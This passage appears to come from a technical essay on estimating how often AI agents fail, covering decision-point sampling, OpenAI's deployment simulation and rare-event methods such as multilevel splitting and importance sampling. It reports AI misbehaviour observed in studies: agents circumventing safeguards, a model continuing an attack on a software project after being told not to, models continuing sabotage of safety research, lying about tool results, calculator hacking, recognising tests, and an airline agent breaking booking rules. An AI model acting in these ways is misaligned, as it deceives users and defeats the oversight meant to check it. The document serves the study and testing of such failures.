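The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems* that none of these failures was really unexpected and that AI safety researchers had long predicted such behaviour. If so, testers could have set up the relevant situations on purpose. He also warns against fixing incidents one by one without addressing their shared cause. That warning applies to OpenAI's new evaluations, which were built from the incidents. OpenAI reports that doing better on them led to safer behaviour in real use, but it gives no figures. Like any list of past failures, the evaluations cover known problems and can't give a failure rate.

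OpenAI also replayed a small set of sessions in which the model had misbehaved, with the new safeguards in place. The safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be minor. But it notes that the model may not repeat the original failure in a replay, because its choices vary and the reconstruction is imperfect. A replay in which nothing goes wrong may therefore be due to luck rather than the safeguards. Since then, OpenAI has seen no serious circumvention in several weeks of limited use, though it doesn't say how many runs that covers.

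A change in the environment can also change the population of trajectories. The three incidents in Anthropic's cyber evaluations depended on misconfigured environments, and no number of runs in properly sealed environments could have shown what the agents would do with access to real organisations.

### A stronger argument against sampled tests

OpenAI's own conclusion is that an evaluation is most useful when it reflects the distribution and length of the trajectories in real use. This suggests a better version of the argument against sampled tests, which originally relied on almost every trajectory being new:

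1. A sample of test runs supports claims about deployment only if the deployed runs are drawn from the same population, or if the tester can correct for the difference.
2. Deployed runs are not drawn from the same population as the test runs, and for long runs the correction is too imprecise to use.
3. So sampled tests support almost no claim about deployment.

The number of possible trajectories now matters only for the correction, where the weights multiply step by step. The first premise is sound. Richard and colleagues similarly write that test evidence supports a claim about a system in use only to the extent that the tested system, conditions, sampled points and measures match real operation.

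The dispute is over the second premise, whose truth depends on the case. It is nearly false for a company that draws past tickets at random, tests the exact version it will use, and keeps the same step limit and permissions, but it was true for OpenAI's model, which behaved differently from the models before it and ran for longer.

Often only some deployed runs differ from the tested ones, and the tests then still give an upper bound on the failure rate in deployment. Suppose 95% of the maintenance agent's deployed runs come from the population the company tested, and the other 5% are of kinds its tests could never produce. If the tests bound the failure rate in the tested population at 1%, the overall rate is at most 0.95 × 1% + 5%, or about 6%, even if every run of the untested kinds fails. That bound is too weak for a company worried about irreversible deletions.

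The company can check part of the premise by comparing its test runs with the first monitored runs in real use on length, tools used, and how often a restriction blocked the agent. If 30 of the first 1,000 real runs last longer than any test run, about 3% of real use lies outside what the company has tested, and it can find this out before any of those runs fails. But this comparison detects only the differences the company thinks to measure.

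## The decision point as the unit of coverage

Checking the new model one step at a time lets the company reuse its 10,000 old runs without reweighting. Each moment when the old agent was about to act is a decision point, and the history up to it is a prefix. With 40 steps per run, the company can sample from 400,000 decision points.

### Sampling the next action

The tester draws prefixes at random from the recorded runs and samples the model's next action from each one, once or many times. A grader then judges every sampled action before any tool carries it out, so the new model can propose deleting the invoices a thousand times without deleting anything. *ToolSafe* (2026) defines the inputs to such a judgement as the proposed action, the history before it, the user's request and, if available, the descriptions of the tools.

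Write Y for the old agent, X for the new one and h for a prefix. The share of bad actions in the sample estimates

r(X → Y) = average, over prefixes h from Y's runs, of P(X's next action is bad | h)

The rate r(X → Y) is the chance that X acts badly when a tester puts it in a situation that Y reached. It is not X's rate of bad actions per decision in its own runs. It is also not the share of runs that contain a failure, because a run has many decisions.

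To estimate the average, testers should draw many prefixes and sample each one once, for the same reason that many tasks are better than many runs of one task. Suppose only 1% of decision points carry any risk of an unauthorised deletion. A test of 20 prefixes with 100 samples each has an 82% chance of including no risky points, while a test of 2,000 prefixes with one sample each will include about 20. Repeated sampling is useful once testers have found a risky decision point and want to know how risky it is.

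Sampling the next action avoids several problems of reweighting. Because the new model runs, the company doesn't need to know its probabilities, and the model can choose an action that no old run contains, such as resizing a disk with the new tool. Sampling 1,000 actions also takes only as many steps as 25 full runs.

A saved prefix also lets testers change one fact and see whether the agent's choice changes. Järviniemi and colleagues did this with Mythos 5's attack on a public software project. They took the agent's summary of its work from just before it submitted the malicious code, and added up to 16 pieces of information suggesting that the project's maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. They then let the agent continue for up to 50 turns with simulated tools. With all 16 additions, Mythos 5 continued the attack in every sample. When the summary also included an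 instruction not to attack, it still did so in 3 of 25 samples. The 95% interval for that rate is about 4% to 30%, and it applies only to one decision point in one transcript.

### OpenAI's deployment simulation

OpenAI tested the method in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues), using about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four successive models in the GPT-5 series, dating from August 2025 to March 2026. Each decision point was a user's message, and the sampled "action" was the model's whole reply, including any tool calls. The researchers picked user messages uniformly at random, removed everything that followed, and had the next model in the series write the reply. An automated audit looked for new kinds of misbehaviour, and language models with fixed instructions counted the known kinds. After the new model's release, the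 same graders counted misbehaviour in its real conversations, so the researchers could check each forecast.

They tracked 20 categories of misbehaviour. Eleven concern harmful content or sensitive conversations, such as harassment or encouraging emotional dependence, and the other nine are mostly forms of dishonesty, such as lying about what a tool returned. For GPT-5.4 the researchers froze their forecasts before looking at its real rates, although they had improved the simulation after its release. The forecasts for earlier models were retrospective. These are some of the results for GPT-5.4, as rates per 100,000 replies:

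| Misbehaviour | Real rate, GPT-5.2 | Forecast, GPT-5.4 | Real rate, GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Presenting made-up facts as true | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The researchers compared the simulation with OpenAI's existing tests, which use real prompts that had caused misbehaviour before. Those tests cover nine of the content categories, which gives 27 comparisons over three releases. In 13 of them, the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation predicted the direction of the change correctly in 12 of the 13 (92%), and the existing tests in 7 (54%). The simulation was right in all five cases where only one method was. Three of those five concern extremist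 content, where the existing prompts drew essentially no unsafe replies from any model and so couldn't indicate a change. Over all 27 comparisons the gap was smaller, with the simulation correct in 20 and the existing tests in 16.

The simulation did not beat a much simpler baseline, which predicts that every rate will stay the same as under the previous model. Williams and colleagues had registered the hypothesis that the simulation would do better. They scored each forecast by the probability it gave to the counts that later occurred, and the simulation scored better in 11 of the 20 categories but slightly worse on average. An earlier version of the analysis had favoured the simulation, though not significantly, before the researchers found that they had recorded GPT-5.2's rate of made-up facts as 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7.

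The simulation was more accurate than a forecast of no change in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of 1.5 or more. This comparison favours the simulation, because a forecast of no change is always wrong by at least that factor in those categories, and nobody knows before a release which categories they will be. A fairer reading is that the simulation can predict large changes, which the baseline can't do by design. For example, it forecast the rate of lying about tools to within 5% when that rate roughly tripled.

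The worst forecast in OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) was for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its browser tool as a calculator while behaving as though it had searched the web. The forecast was a fall from 11.0 to 1.7 per 100,000, but the rate rose to 35.2, about 21 times the forecast. Williams and colleagues accept that errors of this size currently limit how far anyone can rely on the forecasts. The typical error was much smaller, with the median forecast over all the releases off by a factor of 1.5.

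### Prefix error and environment error

A forecast can go wrong because the old prefixes differ from the new model's real ones, or because the simulated environment differs from the real one. To separate the two, Williams and colleagues simulated GPT-5.4 a second time, on prefixes from its own conversations after release. With r(X) for the real rate, the error splits into two factors:

r(X → Y) / r(X) = [r(X → Y) / r(X → X)] × [r(X → X) / r(X)]

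The first factor changes only the prefixes, and the second changes only the environment. Errors in opposite directions can partly cancel. With a perfect environment, the largest remaining error in any category would have been about 2.5-fold, so for calculator hacking the environment must account for a factor of at least eight. The researchers suspect the main cause was sampling replies through different software from the system that served users. They have since corrected this.

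OpenAI considers this good news, because improving a simulation is easier than predicting how users will change. But the 2.5-fold figure comes from neighbouring models in one series, and Williams and colleagues warn against applying it to a model with substantially new abilities. They also found that misbehaviour rates often varied more from week to week under one model than between successive models, although changes to the system prompt (OpenAI's standing instructions to the model) may explain some of this. Prefixes from the latest weeks may therefore give better forecasts, so last month's tickets would probably be a better source for the maintenance company than last year's.

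Real prefixes also make a test harder to recognise. When the researchers asked GPT-5.2 to classify conversations as real use or tests, it called 5.4% of the real ones tests, 5.1% of the simulated ones, and at least 98.9% of the conversations in each group of traditional evaluations. The models rarely mentioned in their reasoning that someone might be testing their alignment, and did so less often in simulation (0.007%) than in real use (0.018%). One reply in the forum discussion of *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* attributes the difference to tool errors and other surprises in real use, such as a file that changed after the model last read it. If so, the simulation had too few of these surprises, which matters because, as Williams and colleagues note, unexpected tool failures often lead models to misbehave.

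The recognition test had GPT-5.2 continue conversations from its own deployment, so it didn't cover forecasts, where the earlier replies come from a different model. *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (Wang, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models detect that they didn't write the earlier replies. Claude Opus 4.5, given a history of misconduct it hadn't written and asked whether the earlier turns were its own, disowned them in 88% of cases. The test had no control, since the researchers had no examples of such misconduct by Opus 4.5 itself. In ordinary coding histories, Claude Opus 4.6 disowned almost everything, including most of its own successful work, while Opus 4.5 partly relied on hidden formatting tags that the test software had left behind. A tester can remove such tags, but a model may also drift back towards its usual behaviour without detecting that it didn't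 write the history. The effect on OpenAI's forecasts for GPT-5.4 was probably modest, because it would be part of the prefix error.

### Simulated tools for coding agents

The chat study left out Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, which may make hundreds of tool calls in one run. To sample what a new model would do, the tester has to supply a result for each call. Rebuilding the exact state of every file and service is often infeasible, and letting an unreleased model act on live systems risks causing the harm the test is meant to predict.

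Williams and colleagues used another language model to simulate the tools. They took about 120,000 recorded runs in which OpenAI employees had worked with Codex on GPT-5.4, each with a complete record of the code at the time, and had GPT-5.5 redo the final turn. The simulating model could consult the original run, a copy of the code, a database of past tool calls with their results, and read-only versions of network services. Because it had access to the original run, it could return the same result for the same command and reproduce failures such as a brief service outage.

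To measure realism, they gave another model a real and a simulated ending to the same run and asked which was real. It picked the simulated one 11.6% of the time when the simulator had none of these aids and 49.5%, close to chance, when it had all of them. When GPT-5.4 redid its own runs, its misbehaviour rates were also close to the real ones. The researchers published forecasts for GPT-5.5 from this method, but no comparison with its later behaviour.

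They acknowledge that the original run helps less when the new model takes a very different path. This could be a serious problem for the maintenance agent. If the new model lists a folder that the old model listed, the simulator can repeat the recorded answer. If it opens a folder that the old model never opened, a simulator without a copy of the server has to make up the contents, and nothing would lead it to include a set of invoices. A simulation can therefore look realistic in nearly every run and still lack the detail that makes a decision dangerous.

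### Coverage as sample size and auditing

Williams and colleagues argue that their method largely turns coverage into two problems: simulating enough conversations and auditing them well enough to find the misbehaviour. A large random sample includes situations that no test writer would have thought of, in the proportions in which they occur. Calculator hacking first appeared in GPT-5.1, and the researchers found that an automated audit of that model's simulated deployment would have discovered it before release. They describe this as limited evidence for their claim, since it involves a single, fairly common behaviour.

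Simulating enough conversations to find very rare behaviour is too expensive. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has less than a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of one million. OpenAI puts the practical limit of its experiments at about one message in 200,000, and still uses adversarial tests for anything rarer.

The audit is harder to assess than the sample size. After GPT-5.4's release, the researchers audited about 700,000 of its real conversations and found no new kind of misbehaviour. By their calculation, this rules out any new kind that occurs in more than about 2.9 replies per 100,000, because a kind that common would appear about 20 times in the sample. But the calculation assumes that the audit never misses a kind that appears at least ten times, and a larger sample wouldn't test that assumption. The audit and the graders also depend on reading the model's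 reasoning, which may become less informative in future models.

The claim also holds only for the population that the prefixes come from. Williams and colleagues excluded business accounts, conversations with attached files and all use through the API, the interface that other companies' software calls. If a new model can do something its predecessor couldn't, users may bring it new work that won't appear in the old conversations, however many are sampled.

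Outside auditors don't have OpenAI's logs, so the researchers also tried 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. The average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44, and the forecasts identified the better of two models 64% of the time, which is better than chance but weak support for a release decision. The researchers haven't tested whether a similar public collection would work for agents.

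### From the risk of a decision to the risk of a run

Suppose sampling shows that the maintenance agent takes a bad action in 1 of every 100,000 decisions, and that a run now has 200 decisions. If the risk is the same at every decision, the share of runs with at least one bad action is

1 − (1 − 0.00001)²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.2%

With 10,000 tickets a year, that is about 20 bad runs. A limit of one in 200,000, like the one OpenAI gives for its experiments, would correspond to 0.1% of runs, or about ten a year. A very small number from a decision-level test can therefore still leave the company with a substantial risk.

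The 0.2% figure doesn't require a constant risk. The expected number of bad actions in a run is the sum of the risks at its decisions, even if those risks depend on each other, and the share of runs with at least one bad action can't be larger than that. So if the risk averages 1 in 100,000 over all the decisions in the agent's own runs, at most 0.2% of runs contain a bad action. The share is lower if bad actions cluster in the same runs. For example, if a run that goes wrong contains ten bad actions on average, only 0.02% of runs go wrong.

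But the average depends on which histories the tester sampled. Suppose the recorded runs stopped after 150 decisions, and the risk at each decision was 1 in 100,000. If the risk rises to 1 in 1,000 for decisions 151 to 200, about 5% of 200-decision runs will go wrong, 25 times as many as the tester predicted. OpenAI found that its models remembered instructions less well in long runs, which is one reason to expect such a rise.

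UK AISI's *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research* gives an example of how much an agent's history can matter. The institute had Claude models work as research agents in 297 scenarios set inside AI companies and found no case in which a model started to sabotage the research. It then gave the models histories in which another model had generated the start of a sabotage attempt. Claude Mythos Preview actively continued the sabotage 7% of the time, Sonnet 4.6 4%, Opus 4.6 3% and Opus 4.7 never. Estimating the risk of sabotage in a run from the 7% also requires knowing how often such a history occurs, and it never occurred in the first test. The institute notes that it could occur where several models work together and one takes over another's unfinished work. It also found that all the models could tell its scenarios from real use when asked, so the zero in the first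 test may be too optimistic.

In other cases risk seems to fall during a run. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute of a task, measured by the time a person would need, much as a radioactive atom has a constant chance of decaying. He withdrew the proposal in February 2026. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, he accepts an analysis by Gus Hamilton that fits METR's data with a Weibull distribution:

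P(no failure by time t) = exp(−(t/λ)ᵏ)

Here λ sets the overall level of risk, and k sets how the risk changes over time. The risk is constant if k is 1 and falls if k is below 1. Hamilton estimates that k is about 0.6 for most models. With k at 0.6, making a task ten times as long makes the exponent about four times as large, rather than ten times, so a constant risk fitted to short tasks would overestimate the risk of failure on long ones.

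These estimates measure failure to complete a task, not harm, and they come from comparing tasks of different lengths. The average risk may also fall while each run's risk stays constant. Suppose half of all runs have a 1% risk of failure at every step and the other half have none. The average risk is 0.5% at the first step, but by step 200 most of the risky runs have failed, and the average among the remaining runs is about 0.12%. To learn how the risk changes with the history, a tester should therefore sample early and late decision points separately and compare similar tickets.

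### Harm made of harmless steps

Adding up the risks of individual decisions works only if the harm occurs at some decision that a grader would mark as bad. *Reassembling Distributed Risk* (2026) points out that somebody can split a harmful goal into requests and actions that each look plausible, so the intent is apparent only from the whole trajectory. It proposes a defence that takes the trajectory so far as input before the agent chooses each action.

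Anthropic's study of agent use shows how much a sample of single decisions can leave out. Claude rated each sampled tool call for risk and autonomy on scales from 1 to 10, with the system prompt and earlier conversation in view. Most calls scored low on risk. But Anthropic can't reliably link requests from its public API into sessions, and it says it can't reconstruct how single actions combine into longer sequences. The scores therefore apply only to individual calls, and a run of low-risk calls could still end badly. Anthropic also estimates that people were involved in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks but only 67% on highly complex ones, where harm can be spread over more steps.

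A grader can catch some of these cases, such as the disguised attempt in OpenAI's incident, by reading the prefix, which would show the blocked attempt before it. But this only works if the prefix includes the earlier steps, and prefixes from another agent may not.

Suppose the new model sometimes tidies the maintenance company's server by moving the invoice folder into the log folder, and may later start an approved script that deletes everything in the log folder older than 90 days. The old agent never moved folders. The new one moves the invoices in 10% of its runs and then starts the script in half of those, so it destroys the invoices in 5% of runs. A tester samples the new model's next action from the old agent's prefixes. When the model moves the folder, the grader passes the action because nothing has been lost. When the model starts the script, the grader passes that too, because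 the log folder in the old agent's history contains only logs. As with compounding errors, only the new agent's own earlier action can create the dangerous situation, so the measured failure rate would stay at zero however many samples the tester took.

Testers can avoid this by letting the new agent continue from the prefix for many steps and grading the result. Williams and colleagues tried simulating several turns in preliminary experiments and found no meaningful improvement in their forecasts. That is reasonable for their categories, nearly all of which a grader can recognise in a single reply, but the finding is weak evidence about harm that builds up over a run. Continuing to the end also amounts to sampling whole runs again from a later starting point, and each extra step takes more compute and gives simulated tools more time to drift from what the real ones would have returned.

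### Decision points and the four requirements

Decision points meet the requirement for sampling from a stated population better than most benchmark tasks do, because testers can draw prefixes at random from logs of real use. But that population consists of decisions the old agent faced. Sampling uniformly from all decisions also gives long runs more weight, as in Anthropic's sample of tool calls.

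A 40-step history will hardly ever recur in real use, but testers can restore a saved one as often as they like. Coverage as a share of all possible decision points would be meaningless, because their number grows as fast as the number of trajectories. Testers can still estimate the average risk across decision points from a random sample.

Every sample from one prefix has the same chance of being a bad action, provided the agent and its settings don't change. The prefix contains everything the agent can see, so testers don't need to group states and hope that the states in each group behave alike. But the grader may need information the agent doesn't have. A command to empty a folder can be harmless on one server and disastrous on another, even if the prefix is the same, so the company should save a copy of the server's state with each prefix.

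The hardest requirement to meet is that results combine into a failure rate for whole runs. The company can add up the risks of individual decisions if a grader can recognise the failure in a single action and the prefixes come from the new agent's own runs. An unauthorised deletion by a direct command meets the first condition, and 300 fresh runs of the new model would meet the second. Those runs would supply 12,000 decision points, and testers could also branch from these to look for failures. But the decision points would give much less information than 12,000 independent observations, because the 40 in each run share a ticket and a server, and the agent's mistakes carry over to its later decisions.

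## Estimating failures rarer than the sample can show

Three hundred fresh runs will almost certainly reveal a failure that occurs in 5% of runs, but the company may worry about one that occurs in one run in a million. If the failure rate is p, n independent runs contain about np failures, and chance moves that number up or down by about √(np). The estimated rate therefore has a relative error of about 1/√(np). Getting the error down to 10% takes about 100 failures, so the number of runs is

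n ≈ 100/p

For a rate of one in a million, that is 100 million runs, which would take about 1,900 years of running time at ten minutes each. Even the rule of three, which gives only an upper limit, would need three million runs without a failure.

Even very rare failures matter when many people use a system. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) cites more than 2.5 billion ChatGPT messages a day. At that volume, a behaviour with a one-in-a-million chance per message would occur about 2,500 times a day.

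In plain sampling, almost all runs come nowhere near the failure. Several methods sample more runs close to the failure and then correct the estimate for this oversampling.

### Multilevel splitting

Suppose the maintenance agent destroys the invoices in one run in a million, always in the same way. It opens the invoice folder, adds it to a list of things to delete, decides not to ask the administrator, and then deletes it. Each stage can happen only after the one before it, so the failure rate is a product:

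failure rate = P(opens) × P(lists | opens) × P(doesn't ask | lists) × P(deletes | doesn't ask)

If each of the four probabilities is about 3.2%, their product is about one in a million. A tester can measure a 3.2% probability with a few thousand runs. Multilevel splitting measures each of the four separately by copying the runs that reach a stage and continuing the copies.

The tester starts 12,250 runs in the ordinary way and saves the complete situation whenever a run opens the invoice folder. Suppose 392 runs do. The tester then draws at random from the 392 saved situations and starts 12,250 continuations, about 31 from each. The copies soon differ, because the model draws its next tokens afresh. The tester saves the copies that reach the next stage, copies those in turn, and carries on to the last stage. The results might look like this:

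| Stage | Partial runs | Runs that reached it | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opens the invoice folder | 12,250 | 392 | 3.20% |
| Lists it for deletion | 12,250 | 410 | 3.35% |
| Doesn't ask the administrator | 12,250 | 365 | 2.98% |
| Deletes it | 12,250 | 388 | 3.17% |

The four shares multiply to about 1.01 in a million. The test took 49,000 partial runs, about a two-thousandth of what plain sampling needs.

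The figure of 49,000 comes from adding up the errors of the four shares. With N partial runs at a stage and a probability q of reaching it, the squared relative error of the share is (1 − q)/(qN). Over L stages with the same q, the squared errors add up to about L times that. A total error of 10% therefore takes

partial runs ≈ 100 × L² × (1 − q)/q

With a single stage, this is the number of runs plain sampling needs. Two stages with a probability of 0.1% each would take about 400,000 partial runs, and six stages with a probability of 10% each would take about 32,000.

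These numbers are for an ideal case in which every saved situation at a stage is equally likely to lead to the next stage. In practice, some situations are much riskier than others, and about 31 copies start from each one, so their results are correlated, like those of repeated runs on the same task. If the intraclass correlation were only 0.1, each set of 12,250 copies would give about as much information as 3,000 independent runs.

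Splitting also requires an environment that testers can save and resume. *Efficient Agent Evaluation via Diversity-Guided User Simulation* (Nakash, Kour and Anaby-Tavor, 2026) describes saving the conversation, the agent's own notes, the simulated customer's state, the database behind the tools with every change made so far, and the random seed for simulated customer-service agents. Testers who use these copies for splitting have to give each one a new seed, or the copies may all do the same thing. The company could save and resume a test server but not a live one.

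The other requirement is a measure of how close a run is to failure, such as named stages or a numerical score. With a score, the tester doesn't have to fix the stages in advance. In adaptive multilevel splitting, as Parulekar and Liu (2026) describe it in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, the tester sets each threshold from the scores of the current batch, discards the cases below it and copies the rest.

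### Weights instead of fixed stages

The product of four shares covers only failures that pass through all four stages. If the agent sometimes destroys the invoices with a clean-up script without opening their folder, the product leaves those runs out. Weighted ensemble sampling, which Liu and Didier's team adapted from physics simulations, avoids this by keeping some runs of every kind and recording how much probability each one represents.

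Suppose a tester starts 1,000 runs, each with a weight of 1/1,000. At a checkpoint, 990 of them look ordinary and 10 have opened the invoice folder. The tester now gives each group 500 places and fills them by drawing runs at random from that group. Each of the 500 ordinary runs now has a weight of 0.99/500, and each of the 500 runs in the invoice group has a weight of 0.01/500, so the weights still add up to 1. If 25 runs in the invoice group then delete the invoices, and no others do, the estimated failure rate is 25 × 0.01/500, or one in 2,000. Liu and colleagues prove that the estimate is right on average, however the tester groups the runs. A bad grouping makes it less precise.

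The main experiment estimated how often TinyStories-33M, a very small model that writes children's stories, produces a toxic story. For one story opening, plain sampling of about a million stories gave a rate of 12.4 in a million. Each weighted ensemble estimate used 14,336 stories. The best grouping used the model's internal activations early in the story and a toxicity score later, and its estimates were as precise as plain sampling with 2.2 times as many stories. With poorer groupings, weighted ensemble was less precise than plain sampling with the same number of stories. Plain sampling would have needed only 0.38 times as many stories to match grouping by the toxicity score alone, and only 0.18 times as many to match random groups.

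Even the best estimates had a standard deviation of 20 in a million across repeats, which is more than the rate itself. The reference rate is also uncertain by more than a quarter, because it comes from only about 13 toxic stories. The method's main benefit at this budget was that it rarely returned zero. A plain sample of 14,336 stories would contain no toxic story about five times in six, while with the best grouping this happened in 2.9% of repeats.

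Liu and colleagues also tested harmful requests on Llama-3.1-8B, a larger model. For three categories of request, estimates from 1,024 responses were within 14% to 26% of the rates from 10,000 plain samples. Those rates were between 0.25% and 3.8%, so the failures were not very rare. Both experiments used single responses, without tools.

### Learning how close a failure is

Because so much depends on the measure of closeness, *SCARCE* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) derives it from data. The method builds on subset simulation, a form of splitting that engineers have used for more than two decades to estimate how often structures fail. An expert normally has to write the measure of closeness. SCARCE instead takes labelled examples of failures and normal cases, represents each by a neural network's internal activations, and scores a new case by how close it lies to the failures.

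On distorted images of handwritten digits, this gave far more accurate error rates than a traditional version of subset simulation. The researchers then tested conversations in which an attacking model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, tried for up to 20 turns to get a harmful reply from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Depending on the turn, 5% to 25% of the attacks worked. To make harmful replies rare, the researchers assumed that only a small share of users, such as one in 1,000, are attackers. The estimates differed from the reference rates by 2.6% on average, but the reference rates were uncertain by about 28%. The result is also weak evidence that the method can measure something the model itself seldom does, because the rarity came from the assumed share of attackers. The conversations involved no tools.

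The method also needs labelled failures from the population it is applied to. When the researchers switched to a different style of attack, the error was about 42%. Recalibrating the method on examples of the new style reduced it to 2.9%.

Wang and colleagues prove that, with 95% confidence, their estimate is at most 20 times too high, assuming that no stage's share is too high on average. The guarantee doesn't limit how far the estimate can be too low, which is the more dangerous error for a company deciding whether an agent is safe to use.

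Parulekar and Liu apply splitting to a model's activations instead of its text. They estimate how often a random input makes a particular word or word fragment the model's top choice for the next token. They take the activations from which the model computes its choice, keep the ones closest to producing the target, copy them, and shift each copy slightly at random, following a fitted description of how activations normally vary. The models had only one, two or four layers, and the target rates ranged from one in a billion to one in 100,000. They measured the true rates on 4.3 billion random inputs per type of text.

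Two methods that searched for suitable inputs often returned zero for the rarest targets. The strongest competitor, which also works on activations, tended to overestimate. Splitting was less biased, but for some targets its estimates were far too low because the fitted description of normal activations was wrong for extreme values. Which method is better depends on how much harm each kind of error does, and a tester who fears underestimates might prefer the competitor. The experiment covers a single token from a tiny model, which is very different from an agent's run.

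### Sampling from a less safe model

Importance sampling, the method for reweighting an old agent's runs, also works with a model that the tester chooses because it fails more often.

Suppose that, at one decision point, the agent's model has a 1 in 10,000 chance of writing a command to delete the invoices, and a less safe version has a 1 in 10 chance. The tester samples 500 actions from the less safe version and gets about 50 deletions. Each deletion counts as 0.0001/0.1 = 0.001 of a failure, so the estimated failure rate is 50 × 0.001/500, or 1 in 10,000. A sample of 500 actions from the original model would probably have contained no deletions.

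In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) use this kind of estimate to measure probabilities of a harmful reply of around one in 10,000 from 500 samples. On tests of misuse and misalignment, their estimates matched plain sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. In the invented example the reduction would be about a thousandfold, because every deletion has the same weight. In real text each harmful reply has its own weight, and a few large weights can dominate the estimate. The method estimates the risk of a single reply to a given query, and the curse of horizon would apply if it were used over a 40-step run.

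A less safe model can also help without weights, through logit path extrapolation, a method that came out in May 2026. At each token, the tester mixes the less safe model's logits (the scores a model gives to possible next tokens) with those of the model under test, and can vary the strength of the mixture. Suppose that strength 0 is the model under test alone, and that the failure rate is 10% at strength 4, 1% at strength 3 and 0.1% at strength 2. If the rate keeps falling tenfold with each step, it is one in 100,000 at strength 0.

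Logit path extrapolation was tested on Qwen 3 4B, using a second version of the model that had lost its tendency to refuse. The task was to identify which harmful requests the original model would comply with at least once in 100,000 attempts, among those it had never complied with in 100. The method did this as well as plain sampling while using up to 30 times fewer attempts. The experiment tested how well the method ranks requests by risk, which is easier than estimating each rate accurately. It also used single replies, though the same calculation could apply to any test that ends in a pass or a fail.

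The extrapolation depends on the line staying straight, and checking that at strength 0 would take the samples the method is supposed to save. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz, 2026) presents a method meant to reduce the guesswork when a developer has trained a model further to make a failure rarer. The method mixes the versions from before and after that training, moving in the opposite direction to the training until the failure is common. It then works in two steps.

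The tester looks for the strongest mixture at which the line still seems straight. This doesn't require anyone to label failures, because the method uses how far the mixture's text probabilities have moved from the original model's. The tester then draws 1,024 completions from that one mixture, labels them, and calculates both the failure rate and the slope of the line:

slope of log(failure rate) = average, over the sampled failures, of the slope of log(probability of that failure's text)

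The formula works because the failure rate is the sum of the probabilities of all failing texts. Its relative growth is therefore the average of their relative growths, weighted by probability. The models' token probabilities are enough to calculate each text's slope.

Reichherzer and colleagues tested ALE on versions of Qwen3-8B that write short pieces of code. In one example, the model should compare two secret passwords in a way that always takes the same time. It fails if it uses an ordinary equality test, because the running time can leak information. Of 41 estimates, 37 were within a factor of three of a direct measurement. The lowest rates were a few in 100,000, which can take hundreds of thousands of samples to measure directly. The tests again used single completions. The method also needs the full token probabilities of both versions, which outside testers of commercial models seldom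 have.

### Extrapolating from the worst cases

Most of these methods estimate how often one prompt or situation leads to a failure. The company will also receive tickets it has never tested, and a few of those may be far riskier than the rest. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses the worst cases in a small test to forecast how risky the riskiest of these tickets will be.

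Jones and colleagues calculate an elicitation probability for each query, the chance that a reply to it shows the unwanted behaviour. This probability can be measurable even if no sampled reply has shown the behaviour. They then assume that the logarithm of the highest probability follows a power law as the number of queries grows. Suppose that the riskiest of 100 tickets has a failure probability of 10⁻⁶ and the riskiest of 1,000 has 10⁻⁴. The exponent has shrunk by a third, and if it does so with every tenfold increase, the riskiest of 10,000 tickets will have a probability of about 0.2%, and the riskiest of 100,000 about 1.7%. In practice, the researchers fit the relationship to the ten riskiest queries in the test. Extreme value theory, the statistics of maximums, gives some reason to expect this pattern for many kinds of distribution.

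For each of 19 dangerous chemical or biological substances, one study generated 100,000 questions that might draw out instructions for making it. It tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base versions of both. It used samples of 100 to 1,000 questions to forecast how risky the riskiest question would be among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecasts were off by a factor of about 50 on average (1.7 powers of ten), compared with about 250 (2.4 powers of ten) for a simpler statistical model. Forecasts from larger samples were more accurate, and 86% of those from 900 questions to 90,000 were within a factor of ten.

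These forecasts concern single replies, and for most of them the researchers could calculate the elicitation probability directly from the model's token probabilities. The company can't do that for an agent. To find out how often a ticket ends in a deletion, it has to run the agent on that ticket many times, and the ten riskiest tickets may all have failure rates too low to measure that way. It could estimate them by splitting, much as Parulekar and Liu suggest combining their method with this one.

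The forecasts also assume that test queries and real ones come from the same population. *Training ML Models with Predictable Failures* (2026) examines the errors that finite samples cause even when this assumption holds. Typically the forecast is too high, which is the safer error. It can be too low when the test happens to miss a rare kind of case that has a high failure rate in real use. For the company, this might be a ticket about a log folder that also contains invoices. If the test includes no such ticket, its ten riskiest tickets won't reflect that risk. The paper proposes training models so that their failures are easier to forecast. This reduced forecast errors in a password game for a language model and in a simple grid world, though neither closely resembles an agent using tools.

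### Counting failures is different from estimating their rate

Nakash and colleagues did test agents with tools. Their method, DIVERT, published in April 2026, saves the state of a run before each message from the simulated customer and later branches from one of those states. A language model reads the run and picks the customer message whose replacement would change the agent's behaviour most. It then writes three alternatives that keep the customer's purpose, and the agent continues from the one least similar to the original.

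In one example, an airline customer wanted to cancel a booking but couldn't prove that it was insured. In the original run, the agent passed the case on and didn't cancel, as the rules required. In the branch, the customer gave an insurance confirmation number, and the agent cancelled the booking although the airline's records showed no insurance.

The researchers used three sets of tasks from tau-bench, with GPT-OSS-120B and Gemini-2.5-Flash as the agents. The table shows some results for GPT-OSS-120B on the airline tasks.

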